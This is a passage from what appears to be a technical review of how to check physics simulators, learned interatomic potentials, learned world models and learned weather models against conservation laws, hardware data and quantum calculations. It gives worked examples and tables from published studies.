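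The engines reproduced impacts with little bounce well but were less accurate for more elastic ones. In Drake and Bullet, the simulated cube bounced less than the real one, so it sometimes slid instead of bouncing and came to rest on a different face from the real cube. In MuJoCo, it bounced more but sank deeper into the table. A one-sided energy check, which flags only energy gains, would not detect too little bounce. Smaller time steps did not improve any engine's predictions, so these were not integration errors.

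Acosta and colleagues also replayed the measured motor torques from 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. Both simulators matched the robot's overall motion well over the 50 milliseconds around each landing. Acosta and colleagues consider simulators suitable for designing controllers that involve impacts. Their data support this for ordinary motion, but no optimizer had searched for the tosses or jumps that the simulators predicted worst.

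The newer comparison by Wang and colleagues covers more kinds of motion. They measured friction, bounce and other properties of real objects, entered these values into three current engines, and left all other settings at their defaults. They recorded 20 real trials for each task. The table gives each engine's error as a multiple of the typical difference between one real trial and the average, so the experiment cannot detect any improvement below 1.

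| Task | Isaac Sim (PhysX) | Genesis | Newton (MuJoCo solver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Cube on a rotating turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Pyramid or wedge falling into a groove | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |

Measured parameters were therefore enough to simulate sliding accurately in two of the engines, but not to simulate bouncing accurately in any of them. Some of the error may come from the default settings and the 5.6-millisecond time step, which Wang and colleagues did not tune.

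Their test with a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls, shows how a simulated collision can be wrong without breaking momentum conservation. In the real cradle, the last ball swung away with 93% of the first ball's momentum. It received only about a fifth of that share in the simulator Isaac Sim and about a quarter in the simulator Newton, and the balls never hung still as they should. If the cradle has five balls, all five swinging off together would give a result like this. Each ball would carry a fifth of the momentum, so the total would be right. Four fifths of the kinetic energy would be lost, but a one-sided check, which flags only energy gains, would allow that too.

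Fitting a physics engine to recordings can reduce its error without eliminating it. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), adjusting MuJoCo's contact parameters to real data reduced the average trajectory error from 1.14 to 0.73. The remaining error suggests that the contact model itself was too simple.

### When two engines agree

Running the trajectory in a second engine can reveal errors that the two don't share. In Zhou and colleagues' stress test, for example, the can flew out of its basket far more often in PhysX than in MuJoCo. A sharp drop in score in the second engine is a reason to investigate, although it doesn't show which engine is wrong. On the turntable, one engine was accurate and another was off by 20 times the normal variation.

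Agreement between engines is weaker evidence, because they often share code or assumptions. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded robot motions in MuJoCo, Newton and PhysX. Newton used a version of MuJoCo's solver, so those two treat contact the same way, and only PhysX provided an independent comparison. Comparing Havok with PhysX in 2015 would not have revealed that both left out Coriolis forces.

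The Cassie jumps show a subtler error that both engines share. When the robot landed on the back of its feet, both predicted more twist than occurred. Acosta and colleagues suggest this is because both engines represent contact as forces at single points, which cannot resist twisting about the axis perpendicular to the ground. A real foot touches the ground over an area. If it presses evenly with 300 newtons on a disc with a radius of 3 centimetres, and μ is 0.5, friction can resist about 3 newton-metres of twist. An optimizer rewarded for fast turns could learn to pivot on one foot with no resistance. Comparing the two engines would not reveal the error, and energy and angular momentum would balance in each.

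Tests against exact formulas have a similar limit. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) compares engines with known solutions for seven simple cases, including a body on a slope with friction. The paper argues that such tests isolate solver errors, whereas success on a robot task also depends on other factors. But the formula and the engine use the same friction coefficient, so a puck with the wrong coefficient would still pass.

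### Tests on real hardware

Real measurements don't share the simulator's assumptions, but they have to cover the motion that the optimizer chose. Yang and colleagues compared scores in simulation and on real robots for 22 combinations of robot and task. The scores differed by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their correlation was 0.97. But in the newly added experiments, the policies had learned from real robot data rather than from the simulator, so they could not have adapted to its errors. The close match is therefore weak evidence about how well scores would agree for a policy optimized over millions of steps in the same simulator.

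*Physical AI* cites a result that is more relevant because the policies were trained in simulation. Researchers used less than four minutes of real data to identify the simulation model that best matched reality. Eight of ten policies trained with that model succeeded at a real grasp, while none trained with the worst model did.

It often takes less work to find out which assumption the score depends on and test that alone than to run the whole trajectory on a robot. The engineer can rerun the policy in simulation with half the friction, some air resistance, stricter motor limits or a foot that resists twisting. If halving the friction barely changes the score but resistance to twisting ruins it, the next step is to press a real foot against the floor and measure the torque needed to turn it. This works only for assumptions that the engineer thinks to vary. Only a recording of the real machine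 in similar motion can reveal a force that nobody has considered.

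## Learned models of atomic forces: energy drift and false minima

Chemists simulate molecules and materials much as engineers simulate robots. A *molecular dynamics* program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and repeats. The forces come from the quantum mechanics of the electrons and are usually calculated with *density functional theory* (DFT), which is slow. Many researchers therefore train neural networks on DFT results to predict the forces. Some of these learned models create energy, which an energy balance reveals within picoseconds of simulated time. Others assign low energies to structures that cannot exist, and an energy balance does not reveal this error because these models still conserve energy almost exactly.

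### Energy surfaces and the search for low points

The *potential energy surface* V gives the potential energy of every possible arrangement of the atoms. For N atoms it is a function of 3N coordinates. The force on atom j, at position r_j, is the downhill slope of this surface:

f_j = −∂V/∂r_j.

Stable structures lie at the minima of V, where all forces are zero and any small change of shape raises the energy. The highest point on the lowest-energy path between two minima is a *transition state*, and its height largely determines how fast a molecule changes from one shape to the other.

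A search for stable structures is an optimizer in the sense used so far. The simplest search starts from one structure and follows the forces downhill in energy. *Basin-hopping* repeatedly changes the structure at random, runs downhill to the nearest minimum, and keeps the new minimum if its energy is lower (and sometimes if it is slightly higher). Both methods minimize the predicted energy, so they favour structures whose energy the model underestimates.

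Morrow, Gardner and Deringer (2022), in *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials*, distinguish two errors in a learned potential energy surface. A false maximum is a barrier that keeps a simulation from reaching a real structure. A false minimum draws the simulation into an unreal structure and traps it there, even if the model is correct everywhere else.

### Forces that are not the slope of any surface

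A *conservative* model predicts the potential energy and differentiates it to get the forces. A *direct-force* model predicts the forces themselves, which avoids the computation needed for differentiation, but the forces may not correspond to any potential energy function. If the atoms move around a closed path, a conservative model's forces do zero net work because the potential energy returns to its starting value, whereas direct forces can add energy each time around.

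For example, suppose a model predicts these forces on an atom held near a fixed point:

f_x = −kx − cy

f_y = −ky + cx.

The terms with k act as a spring, and the terms with c push the atom anticlockwise. On a circle of radius R, the sideways force cR acts over a distance of 2πR, so each anticlockwise lap adds 2πcR² of energy. The atom's total energy is kR², so if c is 0.4% of k, each lap adds 2.5% to it. A clockwise lap removes energy at the same rate. Any other motion of the atom is a mixture of both rotations, and the anticlockwise part grows exponentially while the clockwise part decays, so the gains and losses do not cancel for long.

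The error also appears in the derivatives of the forces. If the forces were the slope of a surface, ∂f_x/∂y and ∂f_y/∂x would be equal, but here they are −c and +c. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, turn this into a measure. They collect all such derivatives in a matrix J and compute

λ = ‖J − Jᵀ‖ / (2‖J‖),

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged and ‖ ‖ is the root of the sum of squared entries. λ is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. In the example it is almost exactly c/k, or 0.004.

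Bigi and colleagues also tested energy conservation directly in two ways, using liquid water. In one test, they rotated and deformed a single molecule along a closed path, with all the others fixed, and added up the work. In the other, they simulated the water as an isolated system, whose temperature should only fluctuate, and measured how fast it heated up.

| Direct-force model | λ | Net work around the loop | Heating of isolated water |
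|---|---|---|---|
| PET-NC, trained on water | 0.004 | 132 meV | 7 K per picosecond |
| ORB, general-purpose | 0.015 | 15 meV | about 70 K per picosecond |
| Equiformer, general-purpose | 0.017 | −241 meV | similar to PET-NC |
| SOAP-BPNN-NC, trained on water | 0.032 | −410 meV | much faster than the others |

A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt. A water molecule at room temperature has about 116 meV of kinetic energy on average, if its atoms obey classical mechanics. The conservative models did no net work around the loop, and their temperatures stayed stable. At the rates in the table, water at 300 kelvin would reach its boiling point after about 10 picoseconds with PET-NC and after 1 picosecond with ORB.

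The work around a single loop predicts the drift poorly. ORB had the smallest loop work but heated the water ten times as fast as PET-NC. The sign of the work also depends on the direction around the loop, so a model that loses 241 meV in one direction gains the same amount in the other. λ does not predict the drift precisely either, since Equiformer's λ is four times that of PET-NC. Bigi and colleagues consider the drift in a simulation more relevant in practice than the work on an arbitrary path.

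A smaller time step reduces the ordinary error of the standard integrator, *velocity Verlet*, but does not remove this drift. Direct forces need not add up to zero, so ORB and PET-NC remove the total force from each prediction. This correction conserves momentum but not energy, so a momentum check would not detect the drift.

### Why a thermostat does not solve the problem

Most molecular simulations use a *thermostat*, an algorithm that adjusts the velocities to hold the temperature constant. A thermostat can remove the excess heat, but Bigi and colleagues found that one acting on each atom separately, strongly enough to hold PET-NC at 300 kelvin, slowed the diffusion of the molecules about fivefold. The simulation then has to run longer to explore the same range of structures, which uses up the time saved by direct forces.

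A thermostat that adjusts only the total kinetic energy disturbs the motion less. With the ORB model, it kept the average temperature at 301 kelvin, but the hydrogen atoms were at 336 kelvin and the oxygen atoms at 230. With another model, rescaling the velocities to keep the total energy constant also left the elements at different temperatures. This rescaling forces the energy residual of the run to be zero.

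Searches for minima can also fail, because non-conservative forces can drive a structure round in circles. Bigi and colleagues started from small organic molecules with randomly displaced atoms and allowed 1,000 steps to reach a minimum. The non-conservative model ORB succeeded in 1% of cases, compared with 92% and 94% for the conservative models SevenNet and MACE. The criterion for success was strict, however. On liquid water, the more accurate PET-NC succeeded almost as often as its conservative counterpart (52% against 58%).

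### Combining the two kinds of force

The remedy that Bigi and colleagues recommend is one model with both outputs. The simulation uses the fast direct forces at every step and corrects the motion with the conservative forces at every eighth step. If a conservative step costs F times as much as a direct one, and the correction comes every M steps, the average cost per step is

1 + (F − 1)/M

times that of a direct-force simulation. With F = 2 and M = 8 this is 1.125, and in practice the slowdown was about 20%. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. Training can also start with direct forces and finish with conservative ones, which reached the same accuracy in about a third of the time.

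Several recent leading models still train on direct forces or offer them as an option, according to *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026). The review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) estimates that differentiation takes two to three times as much computation as direct prediction, and notes that direct-force models sometimes have lower reported benchmark errors. In the water experiments the direct forces were about 30% less accurate, but Bigi and colleagues expect this disadvantage to shrink with more training data.

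Other researchers have developed the combined method further. In *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026), a direct-force model learns to imitate a conservative one, and the simulation rewinds when the two disagree too much. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) says that instability limits purely direct forces to runs too short for realistic use, but it promotes a competing method. Direct-force models do not have to create energy. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) points out that designers can build the symmetry of J into them, and recommends testing loop work and energy drift when that symmetry is not built in.

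### Conserving the wrong energy

A conservative model conserves its own energy, whether or not that energy is right. Suppose the atoms move on a learned surface V_model while the true surface is V_true. Apart from integration error, T + V_model stays constant, where T is the kinetic energy. The true total energy therefore changes by

Δ(T + V_true) = ΔV_true − ΔV_model.

The right side is the change in the model's error. An error that is the same everywhere cancels. But suppose two atoms fall into a false minimum where the model's potential energy is 1 electronvolt lower than at the start and the true potential energy is 10 electronvolts higher. The simulation conserves total energy under the model by adding 1 electronvolt of kinetic energy, so the true total energy rises by 11 electronvolts. A check on the conserved quantity cannot detect this, or any other error along a level set.

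Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-conserving molecular dynamics is not energy conserving*, call the two quantities simulation energy and true energy. They consider it of little use to monitor the first in learned models, because simulated molecules often fall apart while conserving it, and propose estimating the change in the second instead. For one trajectory of a conservative model, that can take as few as two quantum calculations, one at the start and one at the end. (More are needed to find an error that appears in between and then disappears.)

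Software tests of energy conservation have the same limitation. The documentation of OpenMM, a molecular dynamics program, describes one test that compares the forces with the slope of the energy and another that measures energy drift. These tests can find programming errors, but an incorrect energy surface passes both if the forces match its slope.

A simulation can have low energy drift without accurately following even its own energy surface. A bond to a hydrogen atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds. If the bond acts as a spring and the time step is 1 femtosecond, velocity Verlet makes it vibrate 1.7% too fast, so after about 29 vibrations it is half a cycle ahead. Its energy swings by about 11% during each vibration but does not drift. An integrator that adapts its step size can follow the atoms more closely and still let the energy drift slowly.

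*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) goes beyond energy drift, applying fourteen tests of internal consistency to 64 pretrained models without any quantum calculations. One test runs a simulation forward, reverses the velocities and checks that the atoms return to their starting points. The tests separated models of similar reported accuracy. They also exposed one model whose errors against reference data fell during further training while its energy surface got worse, until simulations failed. Most of these tests compare a model with itself, so a smooth energy surface with a false minimum could still pass them.

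### Unphysical minima in small molecules

Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, searched learned energy surfaces for false minima. They chose six small molecules, including ethanol, paracetamol and aspirin, and first mapped their surfaces with DFT. The maps contain 28 minima and 67 transition states and took more than 100,000 processor hours. They then ran the same kind of search on each learned model, from 20 starting structures per molecule.

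The search changed the molecules only by rotating parts of them about existing bonds, so it should never have made or broken a bond. Cărare and colleagues counted a minimum as unphysical in two cases:

- Its SMILES string, a line of text that records which atoms are bonded to which, differed from that of the molecule's lowest-energy structure.
- It contained a hydrogen atom with more than one bond.

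Unphysical minima appeared in all three architectures trained separately for each molecule (NequIP, MACE and Allegro) and in all four models pretrained on large, varied datasets (ANI2x, AIMNet2, MACE-MP-0b3 and SO3LR). GFN2-xTB, a fast method that solves simplified quantum equations, had none, but at low temperature its predicted time for one change of shape in salicylic acid was wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

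Better training data reduced the prediction errors but not the number of unphysical minima. The first versions of NequIP, MACE and Allegro were trained on 950 snapshots of ordinary motion per molecule. Cărare and colleagues then added structures from the paths between minima and transition states. The table gives the average energy error for aspirin, in meV, before and after this change.

| Model | Ordinary motion | Paths between minima |
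|---|---|---|
| NequIP | 2.2 → 2.1 | 517 → 15 |
| Allegro | 1.8 → 1.9 | 567 → 23 |
| MACE | 2.2 → 2.5 | 492 → 15 |

The first versions were accurate on ordinary motion but wrong by about half an electronvolt on the paths. The added data removed most of that error, but the search found more unphysical minima in the new versions. Cărare and colleagues suggest that the extra data made the learned surfaces rougher. The new versions also reproduced more of the real minima, so the added data improved the part of the surface it covered. Every model still missed more than half of the transition states.

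MACE and NequIP compute forces as the slope of an energy, so a simulation that fell into one of their unphysical minima would still pass an energy-conservation check. The number of these minima alone doesn't show how often a search would return one as its final answer, because the false minimum would also need to have lower energy than the real ones.

### Holes in a model of lead

A study of lead found false minima that were more extreme but had less effect. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (Hellyar, Salzbrenner and colleagues, 2026) compared a small neural network with two conventional formulas. The network was the most realistic of the three. It predicted that lead changes its crystal structure at a pressure of 13 gigapascals, close to the measured 13 to 14. One formula predicted the change at 57.5 gigapascals,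 and the other predicted no change in the range studied.

However, when Hellyar and colleagues adjusted structures to lower the energy predicted by the network, many ended with a few atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms apart (one ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres). Neighbouring atoms in solid lead are about 3.5 ångströms apart at normal pressure. The researchers attribute the short distances to a "hole" in the energy surface, where the model predicts a low energy for an impossible structure.

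The holes did not affect the predicted crystal structures. They were only local minima, and none of the false structures appeared in the *nested sampling* runs, which explore each region of the surface in proportion to its volume. Hellyar and colleagues conclude that the holes are too small to affect the thermodynamics. The sampling started with all atoms at least 3.0 ångströms apart, which may have helped keep it out of the holes. A different downhill method produced fewer of the false structures.

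A deeper hole would have been more serious for a search than for a simulation. Suppose a hole has a billionth of the volume of the real minimum but lies 0.5 electronvolts below it. At 300 kelvin, the lower energy makes each point in the hole about 250 million times as likely as a point in the real minimum, so a simulation in equilibrium would spend about a quarter as much time in the hole as in the real minimum. A search that reached both would always return the hole, because it ranks structures by energy regardless of volume.

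### Checks that find false minima

Checking the minimum distance between atoms takes the least computation. A limit of 2.5 ångströms would reject all the false lead structures without a new energy calculation. The limit has to suit the elements and the pressure, and it misses false minima in which the atoms are normally spaced. Hänseroth and Dreßler include a test that can find a hole before a search reaches it. The test stretches and compresses a bond and checks whether the force wrongly changes direction, for example whether two atoms start to attract each other when pushed very close together.

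A check on bonding patterns, as in the study of small molecules, finds structures in which the distances between atoms are all plausible but the atoms are bonded incorrectly. It works when the bonds should stay fixed. In a search for new reactions, a changed bond may be correct, so the chemist would have to restrict the check to impossible patterns, such as a carbon atom with six bonds in an ordinary organic molecule.

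Checking a learned model of a solid often requires comparing it with a trusted simulation. Morrow and colleagues give the example of silicon, which should form crystals with eight neighbours per atom when compressed. In a simulation using one faulty model, the silicon instead became stuck in a disordered structure with ten or more neighbours per atom. The error showed up in a numerical measure of similarity to the expected crystal, calculated throughout the compression. They also recommend minimizing thousands of random structures and comparing the resulting energies and volumes with those from a reliable method.

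The most general check is to recompute the chosen structure with quantum chemistry. The recomputed forces are zero at a true minimum, but a small remaining force is inconclusive because a good model may place a real minimum slightly wrong. The chemist can continue the downhill run with DFT and see where it ends. Cărare and colleagues treated two structures as the same if the root mean square difference between their atomic positions was less than 0.3 ångströms, and the same limit could be used here. This check is practical for a few chosen structures even when mapping the whole surface would take too much computation.

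The recomputation should include forces as well as energies. Morrow and colleagues describe two models of silicon tested on 61 snapshots from a simulation of melting and cooling. One had the lower energy error on the liquid (8.4 against 11.5 meV per atom), but its forces were badly wrong for disordered silicon, and a simulation of the process run with it failed completely. DFT has its own errors, which a model trained on it will inherit. Only a more accurate quantum method or an experiment, such as measuring the spacing of atoms with X-rays, can reveal those errors.

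## Conservation checks on learned world models

A learned force model still passes its forces to an ordinary integration scheme, where an engineer can log them. A *learned world model* replaces the whole simulator with a neural network that predicts the next state or image from recent ones and an action. Feeding its predictions back into the network produces a rollout, which need not obey any conservation law.

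### What an engineer can still measure

A world model has no log of forces. This hardly matters for a body that moves freely, because its energy follows from its mass, position and velocity. For a walking robot, the engineer has to compute the outside force from the predicted motion and check whether the floor could supply it. Suppose a model predicts that a 20-kilogram robot on a level floor speeds up from 1 to 2 metres per second in 0.1 seconds while its centre of mass stays at the same height. That takes a horizontal force of 200 newtons. The floor pushes up with 196 newtons, so with a friction coefficient of 0.6 it can push sideways with at most 118 newtons, and the predicted motion is impossible.

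A network usually has a fixed time step. One trained to predict 50 milliseconds ahead can't predict 25, so an engineer can't halve the step to separate numerical drift from wrong equations, as they could with a physics engine. The tolerance has to be set from the residual in the model's rollouts of ordinary motion or in its training data.

Energy is harder to check in image-based models, because it depends on velocity and a single frame shows only position. If software locates a ball in each predicted frame with a typical error of 2 millimetres, at 30 frames per second, a velocity computed from two successive frames is off by about 8.5 centimetres per second. For a ball moving at 1 metre per second, that is a 17% error in kinetic energy. Fitting a smooth path through many frames reduces the error, but it also smooths away any sudden jump in energy.

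A physics engine stores mass as a fixed number, but an image model can fail to conserve it by making an object disappear or a glass of water lose half its contents. Many benchmarks for video models rely on human raters, AI judges or both to catch these errors. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people to rate 2,000 videos from eight models on 13 physical laws, from 1 (fully implausible) to 5. One of the laws is continuity, which a liquid breaks if it appears from nowhere. The two best models scored 3.28 overall. Such ratings can show that water vanished, but they don't provide a residual to compare with a tolerance.

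*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, lists four abilities that separate a world model from a mere predictor. A world model must produce long rollouts, respond correctly to interventions, obey the laws of its domain and support decisions as they are made. A conservation check tests only whether rollouts obey the laws.

### Accurate positions, wrong energy

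In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) compared prediction error with energy error on three systems that conserve energy: a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Their world model was a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise into a prediction over several rounds, and it predicted how the state changes in 5 milliseconds. They measured the standard deviation of the energy along each trajectory, which should be zero. The table gives it in joules for a 1-kilogram mass.

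| System | Mean squared rollout error | Energy variation, reference | Energy variation, model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios are so large mainly because the reference trajectories, which come from exact formulas or a very precise solver, are almost perfect. Semi-implicit Euler would also do badly by this measure. For the same spring with 1 joule of energy and the same time step, the energy under this method varies by about 0.0056 joules, roughly 5,000 times the reference value. The model's errors are modest in absolute terms. A 1-kilogram pendulum on a 1-metre rod, released at 45 degrees, has 2.9 joules more energy than one hanging at rest, and an error of 0.023 joules is 0.8% of that. The standard deviation also doesn't show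 whether the energy oscillates or climbs steadily, and a steady climb would be more useful to a planner.

It is more surprising that these errors remained after a correction. After every step, Bukowski and colleagues moved the predicted state s back towards its starting energy:

s′ = s − (H(s) − H₀) ∇H(s) / |∇H(s)|².

H is an energy function that another network had learned, H₀ is its initial value, and ∇H points in the direction in which H rises fastest. The correction may have failed partly because H was slightly wrong. Its squared correlation with the true energy, R², was at least 0.9999, which still allows an error of up to 1% of the spread in energy between runs. For the pendulum's starting conditions, 1% is about 0.03 joules, which is as large as the variation that remained.

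### Learned invariants need an anchor

Bukowski and colleagues also trained networks to find the conserved quantity from trajectories alone. Each network assigned a number to every state, and training rewarded it for keeping that number nearly constant from one step to the next. Training also rewarded it for giving different trajectories different numbers, so that it couldn't give every state the same number. The R² between this number and the true energy was 0.71 for the projectile, 0.0006 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. When training also tied the number to the true energy at the start of each trajectory, R² rose to at least 0.996 for all three.

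A network can meet the training goal without learning the energy. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so the network may learn the squared difference between the energy and its average, which can have almost no correlation with the energy. It may also learn a quantity that changes slowly but isn't conserved. For example, the mass on the spring moves by at most 1.6% of its greatest displacement in 5 milliseconds, so its position nearly satisfies the goal. A polynomial version of the network did have the anchor, but after a short training run on the pendulum it had learned mostly the kinetic energy, which isn't conserved, and its R² was 0.78. With twice as many passes and 50 times as many trajectories, it also learned the potential energy, and its R² rose to 0.9998.

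A network's output can correlate highly with the true energy and still be too inaccurate for an audit. With 1% noise in the states, the anchored network's R² was between 0.978 and 0.993, which leaves an error of 8 to 15% of the spread in energy. That error would hide an exploit that added a few percent. The anchor also limits the method's use, because an engineer who can compute the true energy at the first step can usually compute it at every step. A learned invariant is more useful where the physical state is hidden, as in a model trained on video.

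### An energy-like quantity inside DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a world model that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained three copies on video of a frictionless pendulum, without giving them any angles, speeds or energies. Bao then searched for an invariant C among polynomials of up to fourth degree in 12 internal coordinates, which have 1,819 terms. The search favoured a low value of

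variance of C within trajectories / total variance of C.

This ratio is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity and close to 1 for a quantity that varies as much within one trajectory as across all trajectories. Bao used the eight best candidates to build the combination that best fitted the model's own predicted motion.

In the three copies, C correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. This alone is weak evidence that training taught the model about energy, because the same search in six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91. Even random weights preserve some information about angle and speed, and energy is essentially the only quantity that stays constant during a pendulum's swing and differs between swings. More convincingly, when Bao trained three more copies on a damped pendulum that loses 17% of its energy per period, the search found no conserved quantity.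 C varied about 2,400 times as much within trajectories, and its correlation with energy was below 0.1.

C stayed nearly constant while the model received real frames, but drifted once the model ran on its own predictions. At each step, Bao adjusted the internal state to bring C back towards its starting value, with a weaker version of Bukowski and colleagues' correction. This cut the image error over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three copies. As a control, Bao enforced 20 random polynomials in each copy. The error rose by a median of 54%, and fell in only 7 of the 60 trials.

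The control was less clear in one copy, where 3 of the 20 random polynomials did better than C and one cut the error by 22%. Bao has no explanation for this. Bao also tested the correction on the same 52 trajectories used to find C. The improvement of about 3% suggests that most of the error was not in the value of C. For example, a predicted pendulum can have the right energy and still swing too early, which is an error along the level set.

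To use C to audit a robot, an engineer would need to account for motors, which Bao's pendulum did not have. A motor should raise the energy by the work it does, but C has no units, so the engineer would first have to measure how much C rises per joule. The training data also limit how tight the tolerance can be in any check based on the textbook energy formula. Gymnasium simulates this pendulum with semi-implicit Euler, so the energy in the training videos swings by about 12%, and a model that reproduced those videos perfectly would fail a check with a tolerance of 5%.

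### Conserving energy under the wrong law

Designers can also build conservation into the network. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for three bodies that attract each other by gravity. Its *symplectic* model learns one energy function and derives all motion from it, using an integration scheme that very nearly conserves that energy. Wang, Wei and colleagues ran this model and several others for 2,000 steps, 100 times the training horizon. The table gives the change in the true energy as a multiple of its starting size.

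| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Network with a strong training penalty on energy error | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 |
| Network that predicts rates of change (neural ODE) | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 |
| Symplectic model | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 |

Only the symplectic model stayed bounded, but its true energy was off by 710% at the end because, like conservative force models, it conserves the energy it has learned, not the true energy. The penalty delayed the drift but didn't prevent it. A penalty a hundred times weaker didn't delay it, and 123 of its 192 runs overflowed, compared with 61 for the plain network.

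The result of an energy check therefore depends on the length of the rollout. After 100 steps, a check with a 5% tolerance would reject the symplectic model and pass only the penalized network, which later diverges. An engineer should run the check over at least the full planning horizon.

Wang and colleagues then changed the law of motion by testing with a negative gravitational constant G, which makes bodies repel each other. All the training data had a positive G, which makes them attract. The symplectic model received the new value as an input, but in every test its rollouts stayed closer to attraction than to repulsion. Increasing the training data from 32 to 512 trajectories raised the error from 0.76 to 2.67, on a scale where always predicting the average state scores about 1.

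The model followed the new law when its designers made the force proportional to G, since reversing G then reverses the force. A version without energy conservation also followed the new law, but it diverged over long rollouts. Both versions succeeded partly because the designers supplied the correct formula. When the true force depended on G², a model with force proportional to G fitted the training data well but wrongly predicted that reversing G would reverse the force.

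An optimizer that varies a design parameter, such as the polarity of a magnet, can take a world model outside its training data in the same way. An energy check can catch the error if it uses the true formula with the new parameter. Suppose two bodies start at rest and should repel, but the model predicts that they move together until they have 1 joule of kinetic energy. Under the model's attractive force, the potential energy has fallen by 1 joule, so the total is unchanged. If the true repulsion is as strong as that attraction, the true potential energy has risen by 1 joule, and the true total is 2 joules too high.

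Strict conservation is also the wrong assumption for most robots, because they lose energy as they move. Wang and colleagues added drag to the system and found that a version of the model with a friction term lost energy at only about half the true rate.

### Rollouts that agree about the wrong object

A world model can also pass every conservation check and still be wrong about an object's mass or friction. Mehta and Baviskar (2026) show in *IMPLY* that checking whether several rollouts agree with one another, a common safeguard, isn't enough. In their set-up, a puck hits a box at a known speed and the box slides. They take the sliding distances that a model predicts for five speeds and search a table of MuJoCo simulations for the mass and friction that best explain all five. The score is the remaining mismatch, which is small if a single box could have produced every rollout.

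The weakness is easier to see in a simpler case, where the starting speed of the box is known and friction is the only unknown. A model that always uses a friction coefficient of 0.3 predicts slides of 17, 68 and 153 centimetres from 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and a single box could produce all three. But if the real box has a coefficient of 0.6, it slides only 34 centimetres from 2 metres per second. Once someone observes that slide, no single coefficient fits both the observation and the predictions.

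Mehta and Baviskar add two observed pushes to the fit because mass and friction are both unknown. They first tested this on stand-in models with deliberate faults, using 200 objects. The figures are differences in log distance.

| Stand-in model | Mismatch, rollouts alone | Mismatch, with two observed pushes | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct physics | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Different mass and friction in each rollout | 0.310 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
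| Same typical slide for every object | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.368 |

The model that ignores the object scores as well as the correct one unless the observed pushes are included, in which case the score separates the two models completely.

The same failure appeared in V-JEPA 2-AC, a published world model that Mehta and Baviskar adapted to this scene. When they gave it video of two pushes of the object being predicted, its predictions correlated with the true distances at 0.91 across 300 objects, but the correlation fell to 0.05 when the video showed a different object. The mismatch among rollouts was about the same with either video (0.159 and 0.153). When the fit included the observed pushes, the mismatch was 0.195 with video of the correct object and 0.299 with video of a different one, and it was lower with the correct video for 73% of objects.

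The anchored score also helped choose between predictions. For each object, Mehta and Baviskar picked one of three sets of rollouts, made with the right pushes, the wrong pushes or none. Choosing by the anchored score gave an average error of 0.306, close to the 0.303 of a perfect choice and well below the 0.463 from choosing by self-consistency. An error of 0.3 still means distances were off by a factor of about 1.35, so even the best available predictions were not very good. The method needs an accurate simulator for the type of contact involved and at least one earlier push of the object.

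### Mass, water and energy in learned weather models

Weather forecasting provides the largest measurements of mass conservation in learned models. The total mass of dry air stays constant during a forecast and is easy to calculate. Surface pressure divided by g gives the mass of air above each square metre, and subtracting the water vapour leaves the dry air. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model.

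Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) calculated these totals in *PhysMetrics.Weather* for ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. The table gives the average drift per day. Water and energy change in the real atmosphere, so for these two the researchers subtracted the trend in ERA5.

| Model | Dry air | Water vapour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | +0.0003% | −0.10% | −0.010% |
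| NeuralGCM (physics with learned parts) | −0.0001% | +0.02% | +0.003% |
| GraphCast (learned) | −0.0031% | +0.18% | −0.002% |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | +0.0023% | −0.27% | −0.018% |

GraphCast loses 0.03% of its dry air in ten days, which lowers the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals. A passing storm changes the local pressure by tens of times that amount. Pangu-Weather also loses only a small fraction of its energy, 0.0175% per day, but the air above each square metre holds about 2.6 billion joules, so the loss amounts to about 5 watts per square metre, or 2% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

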